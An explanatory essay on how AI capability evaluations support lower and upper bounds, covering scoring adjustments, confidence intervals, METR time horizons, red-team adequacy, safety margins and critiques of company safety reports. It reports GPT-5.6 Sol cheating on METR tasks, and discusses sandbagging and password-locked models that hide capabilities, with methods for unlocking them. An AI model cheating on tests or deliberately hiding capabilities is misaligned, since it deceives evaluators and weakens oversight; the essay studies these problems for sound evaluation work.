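Some scoring rules reward a feature of the answer that has little to do with quality. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, awards points for meeting criteria on a list, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length, deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives both versions:

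| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by almost nine points before the adjustment and is six points behind after it. The unadjusted score is not a safe lower bound on the quality of GPT-5.1's medical advice. The adjusted score might be too low, because the prompt did not mention the penalty and asking for brief answers could have raised it.

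Cheating violates the assumption of sound scoring more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon rose from about 11.3 hours to over 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

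For a lower bound, cheating should count as failure. The model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on honestly, so this rule can make the estimate too low but not too high. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, which nobody has shown. The 11.3-hour estimate also has a wide interval, from 5 to 40 hours, and any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

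Evaluators sometimes raise a score on purpose. For a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI reports both the ordinary score and the score with every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as a success. On the second measure, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 82.97%, just above the experts' consensus score of 80%. This is a sensible precaution when a low score could lead a company to omit safeguards. But the raised score includes successes for answers the model never gave, so it can't serve as a lower bound.

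### What 62 right answers out of 100 support

Even when every premise holds, only the prompt's expected score is guaranteed to be a lower bound on capability, and the evaluator sees one actual score, which may be higher. If the frozen prompt were the best one allowed, its actual score would exceed the capability about half the time. The evaluator therefore also needs a statistical lower bound on the expected score.

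Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 fresh items right. A standard way to find which true accuracies are compatible with this result is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed 0.62, *n* is 100, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 52.2% to 70.9% and contains every true accuracy for which a score of 62% would be within 1.96 standard errors. At 52.2%, for example, the standard error is 5.0 points, and 52.2 + 1.96 × 5.0 = 62.

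The data therefore support the claim that the model can get at least about 52% of such items right, but not at least 62%. With 620 right out of 1,000, the bottom of the interval would be 59%. An evaluator who needs only a lower bound can use a one-sided interval with *z* = 1.645, which gives 54% for the 100 items.

The top of the interval, unlike the bottom, limits only how good this prompt could plausibly be. Another allowed prompt might do far better, so "at most 71%" would be wrong as a statement about capability.

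All of this treats the 100 items as a sample from a wider population of similar questions. NIST found that the usual formula makes confidence intervals for accuracy on a benchmark's own questions too wide, and that two models can differ significantly on those questions without differing significantly on the wider population. Running each item several times makes the estimate more precise, but the number of questions still limits how precisely it can estimate accuracy on questions outside the benchmark.

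The same caution applies to time horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. By the reasoning above, the data support a claim of "at least 1 hour 49 minutes".

### The conditions that belong to the bound

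A lower bound applies to the setup and kind of task tested, including the number of attempts. In its simulated network attacks, OpenAI passes a model if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 5% chance per attempt would pass 56% of the time. A pass shows what an attacker with 16 tries might achieve. For CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, OpenAI reports the average success rate of a single attempt, because it wants to know how consistently the model succeeds and because repeated attempts are easier to detect.

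A model's success rate on a single task can also differ from its average over many tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task therefore can't assume that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing it.

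Other kinds of task can be much harder. The METR author reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because models see poorly. Real software work also tends to be messier than test tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, rated tasks on 16 features such as limited resources and novel situations. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points below what the task's length would predict. The test tasks averaged 3.2 features, and writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

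### Two lower bounds do not rank two models

Suppose model X scores 62% and model Y 55% on so many items that sampling error is negligible. X's capability is at least 62% and Y's at least 55%, which leaves open the possibility that Y could reach 80% with a better prompt. Writing *L* for each model's total shortfall,

$$C_X - C_Y = (S_X - S_Y) + (L_X - L_Y)$$

X is more capable only if Y's shortfall exceeds X's by less than seven points, and neither shortfall can be determined from the scores alone. Shortfalls can be large: Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. Another model that scored 50% would look better or worse than Claude depending on which figure a reader used.

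Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the gap to safeguards against hacking that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Fable's lower score therefore doesn't mean that its underlying model is less capable. For a customer who can buy only Fable, however, the lower score is the relevant one, because that customer will use the model with its safeguards.

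Rankings are often more stable than this suggests. Starace also cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, which ran 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the systems stable. This is evidence that scores often fall short of capability by similar amounts across systems, but the lower-bound argument does not guarantee the same for other systems and benchmarks.

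Which of two systems scores higher can also depend on the budget. In an example from Liu, each question consists of two random bits, and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An older system sees only the first bit, so it can never do better than 50%. On a small budget it always answers 0, which scores 50%. A newer system sees both bits and could be perfect on a large budget, but on the small one it can only give the opposite of the right answer, so it scores zero. The example is contrived, since anyone could reverse the answers, but Liu proves a general result. If a new system can't carry out some strategy that the old one could on the same budget, and can't match it by mixing other strategies, it does worse on some task.

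### How evaluators word the claim

METR called the results of its original study "a reasonable lower bound" because its staff had put limited effort into elicitation and some models might be somewhat more capable. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so METR could have spent more on each task and still paid less than the expert's fee. But most models' success rates stopped rising long before the models reached their token limits, so more tokens would have added little without a different scaffold or a way to choose among several attempts.

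A model's best known success rate is a lower bound because better elicitation can only raise it. But METR converts success rates into time horizons using estimates of how long people take, which can be wrong in either direction, so better estimates could lower a model's horizon. METR thinks its estimates are probably too long, which would make the horizons too long, because the people it hired knew less about the context than professionals doing the same work would. However, METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

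METR has also used "at least" for a different reason. It reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview because its tests had too few long tasks to measure anything higher. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

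The introduction to OpenAI's August system card says that OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but the section on dangerous capabilities calls the results "a lower bound" and adds that other prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. The second description is accurate. Reasoning effort is only one of the many settings in Π, so the score at maximum effort is still a lower bound on *C*. It may not even be the best score across effort levels, since more reasoning does not always help. The July system card instead shows results as a curve across effort levels, and each point can serve as a lower bound for its own level.

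## When a low score shows that a model lacks a capability

A lower bound on a model's capability can show that the model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe to release without extra safeguards requires an upper bound. In July 2026, OpenAI said it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and it built safeguards to match. It also reported that none of them reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a claim about what the models cannot do and so requires an upper bound.

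One prompt that works on fresh items is good evidence that a model can do a task, but even a thousand failed prompts don't show that it can't. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as having a capability if it does the task well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. They point out that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a good prompt may exist that nobody has found.

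### What has to be added to the score

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous if it can reach a score of *T*. Let *A*(*f*) be the expected score of the frozen prompt and *L* the amount that the best allowed prompt or setup would add. The model is below the threshold only if

$$A(f) + L < T$$

The test estimates *A*(*f*) but gives almost no information about *L*. Evidence about *L* must come from other sources, such as how much effort the evaluator put in, how much similar effort has helped in the past, or experiments on the elicitation methods.

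Faults that lower a model's score can undermine a claim that it lacks a capability. Refusals, broken tasks and a strict parser can each make a dangerous model look harmless, even though they don't invalidate a lower bound on its capability. OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes therefore makes sense here. Leaked answers and lucky guesses raise the score, so they can invalidate a lower bound, but they only make a claim of inability more cautious.

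The choice of task matters too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then chooses a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it, elicits the best performance it can on the proxy, and uses the result to estimate a limit on the real risk.

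To show that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator should use a proxy that is easier than the real task. A model that can't exploit a flaw after reading a description of it will probably not find and exploit an unknown one. A model that fails the harder task might still be able to do the easier one, which might be all an attacker needs. However, a model may pass an easy proxy without being dangerous, so if it passes, the evaluator needs a harder test.

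### The evaluator as a stand-in for an attacker

Evaluators cannot try every prompt, but they may only need to do better than the people who might misuse the model. If a skilled team with plenty of time cannot get a model to do something, a less skilled attacker with less time will probably fail too. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) with 100 full-time contractors. This team would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor would likely be more skilled.

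This argument depends on how the team compares with the attackers. A hundred contractors who write excellent prompts may know little virology, and one specialist might see at once that the model's failed protocol needed a small correction. The example also doesn't show what a foreign intelligence service could do. Evaluators who claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore name the attackers the claim covers.

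Attackers can also have the advantage of numbers. Suppose each person who tries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a prompt that works. A team of 100 then has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a million users would almost certainly find one, and everyone else could copy it. Redwood Research accepts that a red team is no match for the whole open-source community, but replies that the team can read whatever methods the community publishes, just as a terrorist can. This covers public discoveries if the team is still working when they appear, but not prompts that circulate privately.

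A low score can also reflect a limited budget. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models solved some tasks with 50 million tokens that they had not solved with 10 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what an attacker willing to pay for 50 million could do.

Evaluators can most easily gain an advantage through access, because a developer can give them a model that doesn't refuse. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. Ordinary users get less access than this. But METR does not list fine-tuning as part of its access, and someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them.

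The most serious difficulty is that people may later discover better ways to elicit a capability. Redwood Research limits its argument to a "stationary" deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. But scaffolds and training methods keep improving, so it proposes that developers repeat the evaluation at intervals and treat the time between two evaluations as roughly stationary. A developer who finds that a model has become more dangerous can then add safeguards or withdraw it. This works only if the weights stay on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall published weights. Redwood Research also doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community. For an open-weight model, a low score at release therefore shows only that the methods available at the time did not elicit the capability.

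A model may also do worse in a test than in use for reasons unrelated to attackers. Training against harmful requests may make it put less effort into dangerous tasks, even after the developer removes outright refusals. It may imitate how a person would do a task when it could do better another way. It may also underperform deliberately. Even skilled prompt writers can't guarantee that they will prevent any of these problems, which is one reason evaluators use fine-tuning.

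### Capabilities hidden on purpose

Real elicitation failures are hard to study because evaluators usually don't know what they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by creating models with known capabilities. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, using the model's score with the password as a ceiling.

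The main experiments covered programming, competition mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In the programming task, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model. Each task had between 3,726 and 15,439 problems. The researchers used 10% of them to train the weak model, 40% to install the lock, 30% to try to remove it, and 20% to measure the result.

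How well the attempts worked depended on what the evaluator had to train with:

| Training material | How much of the hidden performance came back |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of long answers | Most of it, often after a single demonstration |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Most of it, after a few hundred |
| Good demonstrations from one subject only | Usually about as much as with all subjects, though this varied on MMLU |
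| Demonstrations from a weaker model | Often far less than all of it, however many there were |
| No demonstrations, only a way to mark answers | Most of it, if the model's own attempts were good enough to learn from |

MMLU needed more examples, probably because a letter from A to D carries much less information than a full solution. Finding mistakes in code only partly fit the pattern in the first row. A few demonstrations worked nearly as well as many, but the score stayed well below the ceiling, apparently because the model could not imitate the reference answers closely.

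The fourth row matters most for advanced models, because the best available demonstrations may be worse than what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

When the researchers had no demonstrations, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. One version ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model wrote 640 answers and was trained on the best 64. The method can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because hardly any of its attempts were correct.

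Correct few-shot exemplars did not always bring out the hidden capability on MMLU, while fine-tuning on a small number of samples usually closed the gap. The few-shot failure was partly a result of the training, because every MMLU prompt in the experiment contained a correct exemplar and the researchers had trained the model to answer badly anyway unless the prompt included the password. The experiment shows that exemplars can fail to reveal a capability that a model has, but it provides no evidence on how often they fail with ordinary models.

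In 2025, researchers tested ordinary password-locking and a lock that was harder to remove. The harder lock used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing, so that the capability appeared only with the password. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, few-shot prompts and prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it) recovered the capability even with the harder lock, and combining methods helped. Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal values in a chosen direction as it runs, did not recover it.

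Programming was harder, and only further training, either on good solutions or on examples that teach a model not to refuse, removed the stronger lock. The researchers recommend fine-tuning on the task wherever possible. If good demonstrations are unavailable, they suggest training against refusals, and if no training is possible, combining few-shot prompts with prefilling. Steering did worst. An evaluator who can only write prompts therefore has weak grounds for claiming that a model cannot do something, particularly if the task requires long answers.

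### What these experiments leave open

An artificial lock is probably easier to remove than many natural obstacles. A password-locked model follows one simple rule, and it was specially trained on the task that the lock hides, so it is already close to giving good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern by training very small models from scratch, with the lock already in place, to apply a series of simple functions to four inputs. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned the task before acquiring the lock, but the number was still small.

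The researchers consider their results less informative about benign elicitation failures than about intentional hiding. This is a significant limit because most of the failures that evaluators find are benign. For example, a model may have run out of tokens or lacked a Python interpreter, and a few demonstrations of good answers would not give it more tokens or an interpreter.

Redwood Research adds that a stress test can check only whether a method recovers performance that somebody has already observed. With a locked model, researchers can observe that performance by using the password. If no one has seen a capability, there is no known level of performance to compare against, so a method can pass every stress test and still miss it.

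Fine-tuning can also fail because the training tasks are too few or too different from the test tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one kind of task and that task is in the test half, the training won't correct it. Human demonstrations may also be the wrong examples to train on. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so training them to work like people could make them worse.

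Fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it did not have, so a high score afterward may overstate what an ordinary user could get. This errs on the safe side when the claim is that the model lacks a capability, and it's not an error at all if attackers will be able to fine-tune the model.

### A worked safety margin

The claim that a model lacks a capability needs a margin, because the evaluator will always miss something. In an invented example, a model would be dangerous if it could score 50% on a test, and an evaluator measures 35%. The laboratory has records of eight earlier projects in which further elicitation raised a model's score, by 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14 and 20 percentage points.

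| Further gain assumed | Projected score | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 5 points | 40.0% | Yes |
| Average, 10.6 points | 45.6% | Yes |
| Largest, 20 points | 55.0% | No |

The average gain is the wrong margin for a safety decision because many projects gained more. Covering the largest past gain requires a measured score below 30%, so a score of 35% is too high to support the claim.

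The model would cross the threshold with a gain of 15 points or more. If the next project resembles the eight earlier ones, its gain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all nine. It has a 1 in 9 chance of being the largest, above 20 points, which would cross the threshold, and a 1 in 9 chance of falling between 14 and 20 points, which might. The probability of crossing is therefore between about 11% and 22%. That risk may be acceptable for a nuisance but is surely too high for a pandemic.

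Sampling error adds to this. If the test had 200 items, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the model's true accuracy with this prompt is about 41%, and adding the largest gain of 20 points gives 61%. This sum is cautious because the worst sampling error and the largest gain will rarely occur together.

The margin also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as the share of failures removed. A gain from 60% to 80% is 20 points and removes half of a model's failures. For the model that scored 35%, adding 20 points would give 55%, while removing half its failures would give 67.5%. A gain from 20% to 40% is also 20 points but removes only a quarter of the failures, which would take the same model to about 51%. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the result, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

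Records of past gains from elicitation are scarce. METR measured the effect of its own elicitation partly to fill this gap, but says the results allow only "very approximate estimates" of how a model would perform with more work. Past records also cover only the methods used at the time, so a laboratory whose records ended before long reasoning became common would have set its margin too small.

Scores can also change because the test changes. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its time-horizon measurements to new tasks and infrastructure. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, so if GPT-5 had been close to the threshold, a margin that allowed only for better prompting would have been too narrow.

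### A second team and a later check

METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to declare that their safety margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The second declaration implies that another team would probably not beat their score by much. To check the declarations, the guidelines suggest having another team try to raise the score, and later comparing the model's actual performance with the projection. They also suggest trying the procedure on a reference model whose abilities are known, such as GPT-4, or on a password-locked model.

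A second team is useful because it succeeds by proving the first one wrong. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a case in which Meta tested a model for dangerous hacking skills with very little elicitation. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking capabilities turned out to be true, but its tests had given no good reason to believe it.

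If the second team fails to raise the score, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability when the team worked independently of the first. Teams that use the same scaffold and read the same papers tend to miss the same things. If the second team succeeds, the next evaluator can use the size of the improvement as another figure for setting a margin.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessed whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous over the following six months, either by greatly speeding up AI research or by operating independently of human control. METR extended the past trend in time horizons and took a value near the top of the range of projections. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, a projection that can be checked later. Most reasonable versions of the calculation stayed below 20 hours, which METR considered too low for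 either danger. METR also argued that agents generally do worse in messy real work than on its tests, which adds to the margin.

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's standard estimate was about 11.3 hours, which is within the projection. This is weak confirmation, since the interval ran up to 40 hours and METR had changed its tasks after making the projection. METR had also said that the projection would not hold if there was an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. But readers can still compare the projection with the estimate, because METR published a number and a date.

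### METR's evaluations from o1-preview to GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first public model trained to reason at length, and the smaller o1-mini. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" because a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. When a few days of work bring a large gain, a few more may well bring further gains. Scaffolds released over the following months, such as AIDE, did substantially improve o1-preview's coding.

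A claim that a model lacks a capability is therefore stronger when further elicitation effort has stopped raising the score, and readers can judge this only if the evaluator reports that effort. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR states that it spent about one working day eliciting each model's capabilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warns that other scaffolds might do much better. It gave the two DeepSeek-R1 models 8 million tokens per run and the others 2 million. It expected more tokens to substantially help only Qwen2.5-72B, but could not raise that model's limit because the connection to it was unreliable.

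For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one that automatically condenses earlier work. The model seemed to do worse with both than with METR's own scaffold, and its time horizon with Codex was less than an hour. This is much better evidence of a plateau than METR had for o1-preview, although METR could not run the alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

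Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. An outside evaluator can hardly avoid this, since only the developer knows what performance its own staff have achieved with the model. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the word of a company that benefits from it.

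In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

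That argument is reasonable and may well be correct, but it would be unreliable for a model that broke the trend, which is when a warning would be needed most. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Do company reports support their claims?

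Stein-Perlman argues that the safety reports published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic up to June 2025 mostly don't. The main complaint is that the companies gave results and a conclusion without explaining how one led to the other:

| Model and risk | What the company reported | What it did not explain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biological weapons | It matched or beat experts on three of four tests, and did well on the fourth | Why these results put it only "on the cusp" of the threshold |
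| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, biological and similar weapons | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How people would score, or what score would be worrying |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biological weapons | It stayed below the "thresholds of concern" | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, hacking | It solved 70% of professional-level challenges | What score would show dangerous skill |

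The results for o3 are the most striking. Taken alone, the scores suggest that a model that beats experts on tests of knowledge could help a novice make a weapon. It might still be unable to, because laboratory work requires practical skill, but supporting that argument requires evidence other than these scores.

The article also criticizes weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Sonnet 3.6, and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic's report said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may be a fair answer, but it did not explain why. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

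The complaint about missing explanations is the stronger of the two, because anyone can check it by reading the reports. Stein-Perlman calls the elicitation examples cherry-picked, because too little information is public for a systematic study. The examples therefore show that large gaps occur, but not how large the gaps usually are. Google DeepMind's two figures also measure different things, since only the second allows for several attempts. Stein-Perlman's easiest proposal is for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what result would change their minds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checks three reports from spring 2025 against a list of reporting criteria, also argues that published results let outsiders examine the methods.

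For some risks, companies have since stopped arguing that their models lack the capability. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology and hacking, so its case depends on its safeguards, and a better prompt can no longer overturn the classification. The dispute continues over models that might automate research. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.
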